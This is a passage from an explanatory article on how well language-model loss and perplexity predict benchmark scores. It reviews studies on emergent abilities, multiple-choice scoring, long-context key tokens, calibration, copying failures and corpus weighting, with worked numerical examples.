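| General-purpose models | Number | Bits per character | Average score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 0.527 to 0.649 | 47.9 to 63.2 | −0.94 |
| 6 to 7 billion parameters | 7 | 0.605 to 0.649 | 47.9 to 57.1 | −0.81 |
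| 30 billion parameters or more | 9 | 0.527 to 0.593 | 58.7 to 63.2 | −0.75 |

With so few models, a single one can change the correlation a lot. Without Mistral-7B, the best of the small models, the correlation in the second row falls to about −0.67.

Scale could also explain the trend in the table, since larger models usually have both lower loss and higher scores. Every model with at least 30 billion parameters had a higher average score than every smaller model, which one could have predicted without measuring loss. The correlations within each group suggest that loss provides some information beyond the number of parameters. But models of the same size can differ in how much text they trained on, which also affects both loss and scores.

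Loss is still useful for comparing models when scale affects both loss and benchmark scores, but a developer who lowers the loss in some other way cannot count on higher scores. In Parameter Golf, for example, the sliding window lowered the bits per byte even though the model had learned nothing new.

Even when loss and benchmark scores are very highly correlated, the remaining error can be too large to compare similar models. If each model's score differs from the fitted line by 3.1 points on average, and the errors of different models are independent, the error in the predicted gap between two models is 3.1 × √2, or about 4.4 points. Assuming the errors also follow a bell curve, a model predicted to score 2 points higher than another has only about a 68% chance of actually scoring higher. The chance is 84% for a predicted gap of 4.4 points, and reaches 95% only when the gap is more than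 7 points. So loss can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but it can't reliably rank two models with predicted scores within about 4 points of each other. Part of the error comes from the benchmarks, so a single benchmark might not rank such models reliably either.

The two studies also disagree about how much one saved bit is worth. On the straight line of Huang and colleagues, each reduction of 0.01 bits per character adds the same number of points, about 1.4 in the knowledge area. On the curve of Xuyang and colleagues, each reduction multiplies the score by the same factor. Take a line and a curve that both give a score of 20 at 0.40 bits per character and 40 at 0.30:

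| Bits per character | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the straight line | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Score on the logarithmic curve | 20 | 28 | 40 | 80 |

Between the two known data points, the predictions differ by less than 2 points, which is smaller than the typical error. For a model at 0.20 bits per character, they differ by 20 points. Xuyang and colleagues argue that the earlier study found a straight line because it covered only one end of the curve. They report an error of 0.115 for a straight line and 0.057 for the logarithmic fit. However, an error in a score and an error in its logarithm have different units, and the researchers do not report converting one to the other. Neither formula can hold everywhere, because scores cannot exceed 100. The curve in this example would pass 100 at about 0.17 bits per character.

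### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Comparing models from one developer removes many of these complications. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The models shared a tokenizer, a basic design and the same mixture of English and Chinese training text. The researchers saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion training tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

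Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. Another 28 models, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters and different amounts of training, mostly followed the same curves of score against loss. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so −1 means that a lower loss always goes with a higher score. The match is much closer than among models from different developers, but these models differed only in size and length of training.

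Scores on eight of the benchmarks rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. All three models did no better than guessing on these four (25% on MMLU, which has four options per question) until their loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to climb. Du and colleagues think these four benchmarks behave differently because they are harder.

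Researchers had already noticed sudden improvements of this kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Du and colleagues replace size with loss, so an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This can explain the older observation. Suppose that a model with N parameters has a loss of

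1.7 + (100 million ÷ N)^0.3

Models with 500 million, one billion and two billion parameters might have losses of 2.32, 2.20 and 2.11. If an ability appears only below a loss of 2.2, the smallest model lacks it and the largest has it, even though loss falls smoothly as models grow. Defining the ability by this loss threshold also covers a small model that acquires it through longer training.

Other researchers had argued that the sudden jumps come from the way benchmarks count answers. A model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option from 5% to 20% if another option is still ahead. Du and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability of the right option, which stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the same threshold. As a third measure they used the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options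 and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75. A model can achieve 0.75 without knowing anything, by giving each option a probability of 1/4:

(1 − 1/4)² + 3 × (0 − 1/4)² = 0.75

A threshold of this kind limits what loss can forecast. Someone who had only seen models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen flat scores of around 25% and had no way to tell when they would rise. Huang and colleagues deliberately left out models that had not yet acquired the abilities being tested, so their straight line does not include this flat part.

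The 2.2 figure also applies only to these models. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, the loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. If their loss is in nats per token, the usual unit, 2.2 corresponds to 0.71 bits per byte with the tokenizer of model A from the first section and 0.88 with model B's.

### How a better model can lose a point

A benchmark score depends on more than the probability of the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of multiple-choice scores step by step for five families of models. It usually goes like this:

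1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option. Its negative is the model's loss on that option.
2. Convert the logarithm back to a probability.
3. Divide this by the total probability of all the options, which gives the right option's share.
4. Count the answer as correct if no other option has a larger share.

The invented example below shows how a model can get better at the first step and worse at the last. The probabilities are small because a model can continue the text in many ways besides the listed options.

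| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Loss on the right option | 5.6 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Share of the right option | 50% | 33% |
| Result | Correct | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right option five times the probability that the smaller one does, but it raises the probability of one wrong option even more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by a factor of a thousand or more.

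To measure the effect, the researchers calculated the correlation, for each question, between models' results and the amount of computation used to train them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm from step 1. Step 2 does not change the order of the models, so it leaves rank correlations unchanged. After step 3, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 reduced the correlations further. Using the Brier score in place of step 4 did not restore the correlations to their level before step 3, because the score also depends on the wrong options.

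These results start from the loss on the answer itself. The loss on a large corpus is less directly related to test scores because it is an average over millions of other tokens, so a model could have a lower loss on web pages without assigning better probabilities to the answers on a particular test.

Averaging over all the questions in a benchmark smooths out some of this noise, but Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the errors do not simply cancel. A change in a wrong option's probability affects the score only if that option was close to overtaking the right one or already ahead of it. The average probability given to wrong options is not enough to work out how often such changes affect the score.

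### How often are scores predictable?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common such problems are by revisiting 46 tasks that Samir Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 to relate loss to benchmark performance. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Of the 46 tasks, 18 (39%) met this criterion.

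On some of the other 28 tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. Others had no trend, or too much noise to see one clearly. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then improved sharply, as MMLU scores did in the experiments by Du and colleagues.

The 39% figure shows that a good fit between loss and scores on a few popular benchmarks, or on an average of many, is little evidence of how well loss will predict scores on another task. Loss and ability can still be related in the remaining cases. On tasks with a sharp late improvement, models with lower loss do eventually score higher, but a straight line cannot predict when.

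Lourie and colleagues also found that the same task could show different patterns in different research projects. They compared ten tasks that two projects had in common. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project seemed to show no trend, but its models covered only a narrow range of losses. The trend was visible in the other project, whose models covered a wider range.

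The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another web collection, had the same relationship between loss and HellaSwag scores when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher than those trained on RedPajama at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which training collection looked better.

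Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they accept that better methods might make scores easier to predict. They advise checking the relationship for each task and setup before relying on it.

### Forecasting scores without the loss

Researchers at Apple thought the loss itself was part of the problem. Forecasters often predict a large model's loss from its training budget, then use that loss to predict its score. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) instead predicted the score directly from the training budget. They did 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the models on 12 benchmarks.

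Their formula is

−ln Q = A ÷ Cᵅ

where C is the amount of computation used in training, Q is the accuracy, and A and α are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. It applies to models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. For multiple-choice questions, Q is the accuracy after a correction for guessing:

Q = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy from guessing)

With four options, for example, an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 20%.

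If α is 0.3, ten times as much computation cuts −ln Q roughly in half. A model that starts with an accuracy of 2% would improve like this:

| Computation | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln Q | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% |

Gains in benchmark scores are small at first, then large, then small again. A smooth curve can therefore look like a sudden improvement to someone who sees only part of it.

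The researchers fitted the direct formula to smaller training runs and used it to forecast the scores of models with budgets up to 6.7 times as large. The forecasts were wrong by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage method often fitted the smaller models better than the direct formula did, but it did worse on the large models because errors in the predicted loss led to further errors in the predicted score.

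This result is consistent with loss being a good measure of these models. Krajewski and colleagues also compared accuracy with several kinds of loss, and a simple S-shaped curve accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. When every model has the same design and training data, the budget largely determines both the loss and the score, so predicting the loss first adds a source of error but little information.

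A training budget is much less useful for comparing models from different developers. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 instead of their usual mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, the scores on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing. The budgets were similar, so a formula based only on the budget would not have predicted the drop, though the loss on a sample of code would probably have revealed it.

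The results also leave the findings of Lourie and colleagues largely intact. The Apple researchers chose 12 popular benchmarks, whereas the 46 tasks in the other study included many less common ones, and they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 percentage points above guessing. They acknowledge that forecasts are reliable only above a certain training-run size, which differs by task. Their formula cannot predict when a score will start to rise if every model so far scores no better than guessing.

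### Using experts' solutions instead of web pages

Ordinary web text may be too far removed from difficult reasoning to show which models are good at it. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) therefore had models give probabilities for each next token in worked solutions to benchmark problems, instead of solving the problems themselves. In most of the experiments, the experts that wrote these solutions were stronger language models.

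The researchers calculated 80 statistics from these probabilities. One is the loss on the solution, and another is how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely, with more weight on common tokens. Others measure how uncertain the model was, or how confident it was when its most likely token differed from the expert's.

They tested the method on 18 reasoning models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters and on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Each time, they used the scores on four benchmarks to choose or combine the statistics, then checked how well the result ranked the models on the other two:

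| Measure | Average rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on web pages | 0.36 |
| Loss on experts' solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The researchers reversed the sign of the losses, so a positive number means that better prediction goes with a higher score.

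The first row does not directly contradict Huang and colleagues, though it appears to be strong evidence against the claim that loss measures ability. Their study compared only base models, while all 18 models here had been through post-training, which changes the probabilities they assign to ordinary text. The second row is harder to explain by the choice of text, because that loss was measured on solutions to the same kind of problem as the test. The ways a model's probabilities differ from the expert's choices seem to contain useful information that average loss leaves out.

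The comparison with the combined statistics is somewhat uneven. Calculating the loss on web pages required no benchmark scores, but the researchers found the combinations using the real scores of 60% of the models on the four other benchmarks. These models were also among the 18 that they later ranked. A model that does well on four reasoning benchmarks will often do well on two more, so the combined statistics had a considerable advantage.

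Patel and colleagues also tried to forecast how a single model would improve during pre-training. They used versions of OLMo-3-7B from the first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores on ten easier benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with their statistics, 5.9 with the loss on web pages and 5.5 with the amount of training. Their statistics were much more accurate than the loss on HellaSwag, with an error of 0.3 points compared with 9.4, but less accurate on the easier version of the ARC science questions, with an error of 4.9 points compared with 0.1. Their statistics gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks, the loss on three and the amount of training on two.

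In a third experiment, the researchers used very small models to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model with a billion parameters. They trained small models on each collection and ranked the collections by how often the expert's token was among a model's top five. Models with only 4 million parameters put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order. Matching this accuracy with ordinary benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much computation, because models this small mostly guess on benchmarks. A model far too weak to solve a problem can still get better at following someone else's solution, and this improvement can be measured before any benchmark score starts to rise. The researchers showed this only for fairly simple multiple-choice questions, so it is not yet clear whether such small models could also predict which training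 text is best for difficult reasoning.

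## What can an average loss hide?

Average loss counts every token equally, but success at a task can depend on just a few of them. Suppose a worked solution is 4,000 bytes long and one token determines the answer, for example by choosing whether to add or subtract. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 will usually choose correctly when it writes the solution itself, while a model that gives it 0.1 will usually choose incorrectly. The first model's loss on that token is only log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 3.17 bits, lower, which reduces the average over the whole solution by about 0.0008 bits per byte.

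The weaker model could make up this difference without improving at the decisive step. At 4.5 bytes per token, the solution has about 890 tokens. Raising the probability of each token except the decisive one by a quarter of a percent, for example from 0.5000 to 0.5012, also saves about 3.17 bits in total. Both models would then have the same loss, but the weaker one would still fail nine times out of ten. That failure rate matters less if someone can check many attempts.

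Training usually improves easy and decisive tokens together, which may be one reason loss tracks benchmark scores as well as it does. Loss can fail to track those scores when most of a text is predictable without the ability the benchmark tests.

### Key tokens in long documents

Developers who extended their models' context windows often pointed to low perplexity on long texts as evidence that the models could use all that context. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested this with LongEval, a benchmark in which a model has to find a number in one line of a very long list. Most words in the answer only repeat the question, so a model can predict them without finding the right line. The researchers therefore measured perplexity separately on the number and on the other tokens:

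| Model and prompt length | Accuracy | Perplexity on the number | Perplexity on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, 2,000 tokens | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B, 28,000 tokens | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B, 2,000 tokens | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B, 28,000 tokens | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed another way to find the tokens that depend on distant context:

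1. A strong language model, the evaluator, predicts each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens.
2. A token counts as a key token if the full text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable, and if its probability with the full text is above 0.14. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict with any amount of context.
3. The researchers calculate the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

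They applied this to nine models and 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in such reports benefit this much from distant context. These are the correlations with three long-context benchmarks, where a useful measure should be close to −1:

| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on key tokens | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

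The first row probably makes ordinary perplexity look like a worse measure than it is. The nine models use different tokenizers, and those with larger vocabularies tend to have a higher perplexity per token, for the reason given in the first section. Tokenizers can't explain everything, though. Yarn-7B and Mistral-7B have vocabularies of about the same size and nearly the same ordinary perplexity (4.17 and 4.25), but their perplexities on the key tokens are 3.67 and 2.68. Tokenizer differences also don't affect the results for Yi-6B and CLEX-7B, which compare each model only with itself.

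Fang and colleagues then gave more weight during training to tokens that benefit from distant context. In one experiment, Llama 2 reached 46% accuracy on LongEval after 200 steps of this training, compared with 24% after 200 steps with the ordinary loss.

Other researchers have defended ordinary perplexity. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) found that lower perplexity generally went with better results on long-context tasks, at least for models with exact attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that draws information from earlier tokens, and exact attention does so without approximation. The study suggests that earlier work missed the connection because it lacked controls and used noisy data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) likewise reports a significant correlation among versions of one Llama 2 model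 whose context researchers had extended in different ways.

Controlled training does not always remove the discrepancy. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained models with different kinds of attention on the same data. In some, every layer could draw on all earlier tokens. In others, half of the layers could see only the last 128 tokens. The researchers also tried a version of this second design in which the full-attention layers received no information about the tokens' positions. All these models had almost the same loss on web pages, but not the same skill with long texts:

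| Attention | Short benchmarks, 0.22 billion parameters | RULER, 0.22 billion | RULER, 0.66 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.1 | 25.1 | 47.2 |
| Half limited to 128 tokens | 38.0 | 35.3 | 46.1 |
| Half limited, no positions in the other half | 37.9 | 44.8 | 52.9 |

The web pages mostly tested short-range prediction, so the loss on long documents might have revealed more. The differences between kinds of attention also shrank with further training. But the study suggests why models trained on ordinary loss are slow to learn to retrieve distant information. When half of the layers could see the last 2,048 tokens, the other half took longer to learn to look further back. The nearer tokens already contained most of what the model needed to predict the next one, so looking further reduced the loss very little.

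A drawback of restricting perplexity to key tokens is that someone has to decide which tokens matter. Fang and colleagues needed a strong evaluator and two thresholds to choose them. When each model chose its own key tokens, nearly all the scores fell between 1.64 and 1.75 and no longer showed which models were good at long documents. When the researchers gave tokens gradual weights instead of keeping or discarding them, the correlation with LongBench weakened from −0.96 to −0.43. Average loss requires none of these choices, which leaves less room for picking a formula that happens to match the benchmarks. The selection also applies to only one ability, since tokens that depend on distant text do not necessarily reveal skill at arithmetic.

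However, key-token perplexity is still a form of prediction loss, and researchers can forecast it. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained models of five sizes with different amounts of short and long text. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the larger models' loss on key tokens with an average error below 2%. In a longer run with a 1.22-billion-parameter model, RULER scores kept rising as training continued. These results support measuring loss on the relevant tokens, at least for handling long text.

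### Accuracy and confidence

Even when every token matters equally, a model can have a lower loss and give fewer correct answers. Take a test with two options per question, and suppose that a model always gives its preferred option the same probability c, its confidence. If it is right on a share a of the questions, then

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

These are the results for two invented models:

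| | Overconfident model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Loss from correct answers | 0.009 | 0.138 |
| Loss from wrong answers | 0.461 | 0.285 |
| Total loss in nats per question | 0.470 | 0.423 |

The overconfident model answers more questions correctly than the calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. But each wrong answer adds 4.6 nats to the overconfident model's total loss, compared with 1.9 for the calibrated model.

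Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, used this formula to draw equal-perplexity curves, which show all the combinations of accuracy and confidence that give the same loss. If a model has loss L, another model with confidence c achieves the same loss when its accuracy is

a = [L + ln(1 − c)] ÷ [ln(1 − c) − ln c]

For example, a model that guesses at random but states a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.714 nats. A more confident model needs at least this accuracy to match it:

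| Confidence | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy needed | 58% | 65% | 72% | 85% |

A model with a confidence of 0.9 could be right 70% of the time and still have a higher loss than random guessing. The accuracy needed to beat random guessing approaches 100% as the model's confidence approaches 1.

Higher confidence can also make up for lower accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.6 has a loss of 0.551, while one that is right 77% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.542. Someone choosing by perplexity would pick the second model, even though it makes more than twice as many errors.

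Real models don't have the same confidence on every question, so Veličković and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a property called parity. They saved the model every 100 steps during 5,000 steps of training and tested each saved version on new strings of similar length and on strings of 128 bits.

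On the shorter strings, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so loss was a good guide to the most accurate version. On the longer strings, versions with a higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate version had one of the worst losses and was one of the most confident. When it was wrong, it gave the correct answer a very low probability, which raised its average loss a lot.

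The experiment tested one small model on a problem that is unusually hard for transformers, and the long strings were eight times the maximum training length. The results support the conclusion that choosing a model by its loss becomes risky when the test text differs greatly from the training text, but not the broader claim in the paper's title.

There is also a good reason to penalize false confidence, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose someone gains one point for acting on a correct answer, loses ten for acting on a wrong one, and gets zero for ignoring the answer. Acting makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. If they trusted the overconfident model's stated 0.99, they would always act and lose 0.1 points per question on average. With the calibrated model, they would ignore the answers and lose nothing. The ranking by loss is the useful one here,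 even though the calibrated model is less accurate.

For other purposes the penalty can be misleading, because overconfidence is sometimes easy to correct. If a developer found the overconfident model was right 90% of the time and changed its stated probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss would fall from 0.470 to 0.325 with the same answers. Reporting accuracy alongside loss, or measuring loss again after such a correction, would distinguish a lack of knowledge from badly chosen probabilities.

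### One wrong bit in a long copy

A tiny difference in average loss can make a large difference in results when outputs are long. If a model copies 100 bits by sampling and gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99, it makes a perfect copy only 37% of the time. With a probability of 0.9999, it succeeds 99% of the time, though its loss is only 0.01 nats per bit lower.

Veličković and colleagues prove that a model can even fail every time at copying a string of bits while its loss is close to that of a model that copies perfectly. The model reads the string followed by a stop mark, then has to reproduce it, always writing the bit to which it assigns the higher probability. The proof covers transformers that read from left to right and have *compact* position encodings, meaning that the numbers representing a token's position stay within fixed limits however long the text is. Most current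 designs meet this condition.

The proof builds on a theorem in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For any small limit on how far a model's next-token probabilities may move, such as 0.01, there is a matching fraction of the prompt, perhaps 1%. Changing a smaller fraction of the tokens never moves the probabilities by more than the limit, provided the last token stays the same. The matching fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the prompt.

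The argument for copying then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the model can copy the beginning of a certain infinite string correctly at every length, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 0.999.
2. Take the first 1,000 bits and flip one of them. This changes only about 0.1% of the prompt, which is below 1%.
3. The model's probabilities move by at most 0.01, so it still gives every bit of the original string a probability of at least 0.989.
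4. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.

The wrong bit has a large loss, but the average divides it by the length of the string. If the model gives 0.001 to the flipped bit and 0.999 to each of the others, the losses are:

| Length in bits | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per bit on the original string | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Loss per bit on the changed string | 0.0701 | 0.0079 | 0.0017 |

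The theorem requires only that the model give each correct bit a probability above 1/2 by some fixed margin. As this probability approaches 1, the loss on the failed copy approaches zero. Veličković and colleagues add that the same averaging weakens the training signal, so further training on very long strings would barely correct the mistake.

They calculate each loss with the model's own earlier output as context, whereas ordinary scoring uses the true text, but the conclusion is the same either way. With the true text, the flipped bit would be the last token when the model predicted the next bit, so the theorem by Pasten and colleagues would not cover that prediction. But this adds at most one more badly predicted bit, whose effect on the average also disappears as the string grows, provided no probability falls below some tiny minimum, as the proof already assumes.

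To test the theory, the researchers used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. They compared strings of zeros with strings that were the same except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the models' probability of writing the final 1 collapsed, while the losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it miscounted and sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its reply too early. The trend fits the theorem, but the predicted effect is hard to separate from ordinary miscounting in Gemma.

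Pasten and colleagues give an example in which the mistake is easier to see. In the sequence 1 0 1 00 1 000 1 0000, each group of zeros is one longer than the previous one. Ones become so rare that someone who always guessed 0 would be right on about 99.8% of the first 500,000 symbols without noticing the rule. They prove that no transformer with compact position encodings can learn to continue both this sequence and an endless string of zeros correctly at every length beyond some point.

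The practical importance of these theorems is uncertain. They guarantee that failures exist at some length, which could be far beyond a model's context window, and they don't show how often the strings that cause them occur in the texts people use. The limit also depends on the model's design. When Pasten and colleagues adjusted the attention calculation for the length of the text, models became much more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

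The failure also remains in the total loss. Encoding the flipped bit takes about 10 bits at any length, which looks negligible only when divided by the length. But on a large and varied corpus, a researcher could not recognize those 10 bits among millions of others. Counting perfect copies would expose the problem immediately.

### The same loss from different networks

Two networks can also make nearly identical predictions by different internal methods. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that these differences affect how well a model can learn new tasks. Its models learned to fill in a hidden word in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. The sentences came from artificial sources with known probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the minimum possible loss (the entropy) and check that the models came close to it.

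They then trained simple classifiers to use the networks' internal activity for new tasks, such as identifying the grammatical category of part of a sentence. They found three ways to change the results of these tasks with almost no change in the loss:

- *Longer training.* Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.
- *Larger models.* Accuracy rose by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three datasets as models grew.
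- *Harmful training.* The researchers added a training objective designed to make the network less useful for later tasks while keeping its predictions good.

They also gave a classifier only the true probabilities of the hidden word, as if a network contained nothing but a perfect table of predictions. This had the lowest possible loss and the worst results:

| | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
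|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Harmful training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Liu and colleagues connect these differences to flatness, which describes how little the loss rises when someone makes small changes to a network's parameters. They measure it with the trace of the Hessian, the sum over all parameters of the second derivative of the loss. Near a minimum, if each parameter receives an independent random change with variance σ²,

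expected increase in loss ≈ ½ × σ² × trace

A smaller trace therefore means a flatter minimum. On a third task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model with harmful training had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that the randomness in ordinary training keeps moving a network towards flatter solutions after it reaches the lowest loss. This could explain why longer training helped.

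An example with brackets shows why flatter solutions might be more useful. Each sentence contains equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model must predict a hidden one. One network counts the brackets to find which kind is missing. Another combines many random features whose errors happen to cancel. Both can predict the hidden bracket perfectly, but only the counting network has a feature that directly helps with a new task, such as finding how unbalanced an arbitrary string is. Liu and colleagues prove that the counting network is the flattest solution in this simplified setting.

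These results concern what a network can learn next, so they don't contradict using loss to compare what models can already do. Two models that both reach the minimum loss have zero KL divergence from the source, so they give the same probabilities on its texts and would write the same kind of text. Their internal differences matter only when someone trains them further or applies them to unfamiliar text. As far as anyone can tell, real language models are also much further from the minimum than these artificial ones.

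Newer experiments show similar differences in ordinary language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during pre-training. In all five groups of models, a lower pre-training loss sometimes led to better results after further training, but in three of the groups it sometimes led to worse results.

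*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested flatness more directly by using training methods that favor flatter solutions. Models trained this way forgot less during later training, even though the methods did not always lower the original loss. In billion-parameter models, the benefit appeared after further training on two mathematics datasets and an instruction dataset, but not on music data.

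## What does the choice of text decide?

Most corpora contain several kinds of writing. The loss on the whole corpus is then a weighted average of the losses on its parts:

loss on the corpus = Σ w_d × L_d

Here L_d is the model's loss on text of kind d, and w_d is that kind's share of the corpus (in bytes, if the loss is in bits per byte). Anyone who picks a corpus also picks these weights. They form an *implicit task distribution*, which determines how much each skill counts towards the score.

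The weights can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose model X needs 0.80 bits per byte on web pages and 0.60 on mathematics, while model Y needs 0.82 and 0.50. These are their scores on three mixtures:

| Share of web text | 90% | 83.3% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.780 | 0.767 | 0.700 |
| Model Y | 0.788 | 0.767 | 0.660 |

Model Y's advantage in mathematics (0.10) is five times as large as model X's advantage on web pages (0.02). Model X therefore wins only if the corpus has more than five times as much web text as mathematics, which means a web share above 83%.

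### What sets the weights

A skill's influence on the total loss is the number of times the text requires it, multiplied by the bits it saves each time. Suppose a million bytes of web pages contain 2,000 dates and 20 written-out sums. If knowing how each website writes its dates saves 3 bits per date, it saves 6,000 bits in total. If arithmetic saves 10 bits per sum, it saves only 200. Knowing the date formats then affects the total loss 30 times as much as knowing arithmetic.

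Usefulness and difficulty don't affect this calculation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that eventually names the culprit. A model would have to solve the case from the evidence to predict the name, whereas the mystery's author could choose the murderer first. But with ten equally likely suspects, solving the case saves only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, hardly more than one date format saves.

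People also leave much of their thinking out of what they write. A published proof usually omits the failed attempts, so a model's predictive loss on mathematics papers depends little on whether it can notice that an approach isn't working.

Names, dates and numbers take many bits, but a token helps distinguish two models only if one of them predicts it better. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of randomly generated keys, the strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services. If a key consists of random digits from 0 to 9 and a to f, each digit takes 4 bits for any model that recognizes the format. If such digits make up a tenth of a corpus, they add 0.4 bits per byte to every such model's loss and shrink the gaps between the models by a tenth. A model that remembers more facts does predict the names of real people better, so a corpus with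 many such names favors it.

The language and style of the text matter too. An English corpus gives no weight to Swahili, and even within English, a few common words and word parts, called tokens, account for much of the loss. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 domains, or kinds of English text and computer code. On pages from popular websites, 5% of the tokens in a model's vocabulary accounted for about half of its total loss. The average loss on these common tokens was low, but they appeared often enough to make up that share.

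Document length also affects perplexity. Posts from Gab, a social network, had high perplexities, while long discussion threads from 4chan had lower ones. Magnusson and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the amount of context available.

### Do models learn common skills first?

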